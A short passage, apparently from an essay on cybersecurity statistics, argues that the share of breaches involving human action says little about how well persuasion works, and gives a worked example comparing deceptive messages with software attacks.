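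A statistic on how many breaches involve human action would also be a poor measure of persuasion. It can include breaches in which nobody persuaded anyone, such as when an employee leaves a key in a public file or sends data to the wrong address. And it doesn't measure how often persuasion succeeds. Suppose criminals send a million deceptive messages and make 10,000 attacks on software, and each method leads to 100 breaches. Persuasion then accounts for half of the breaches, but each attack on software was 100 times as likely to work as each message.
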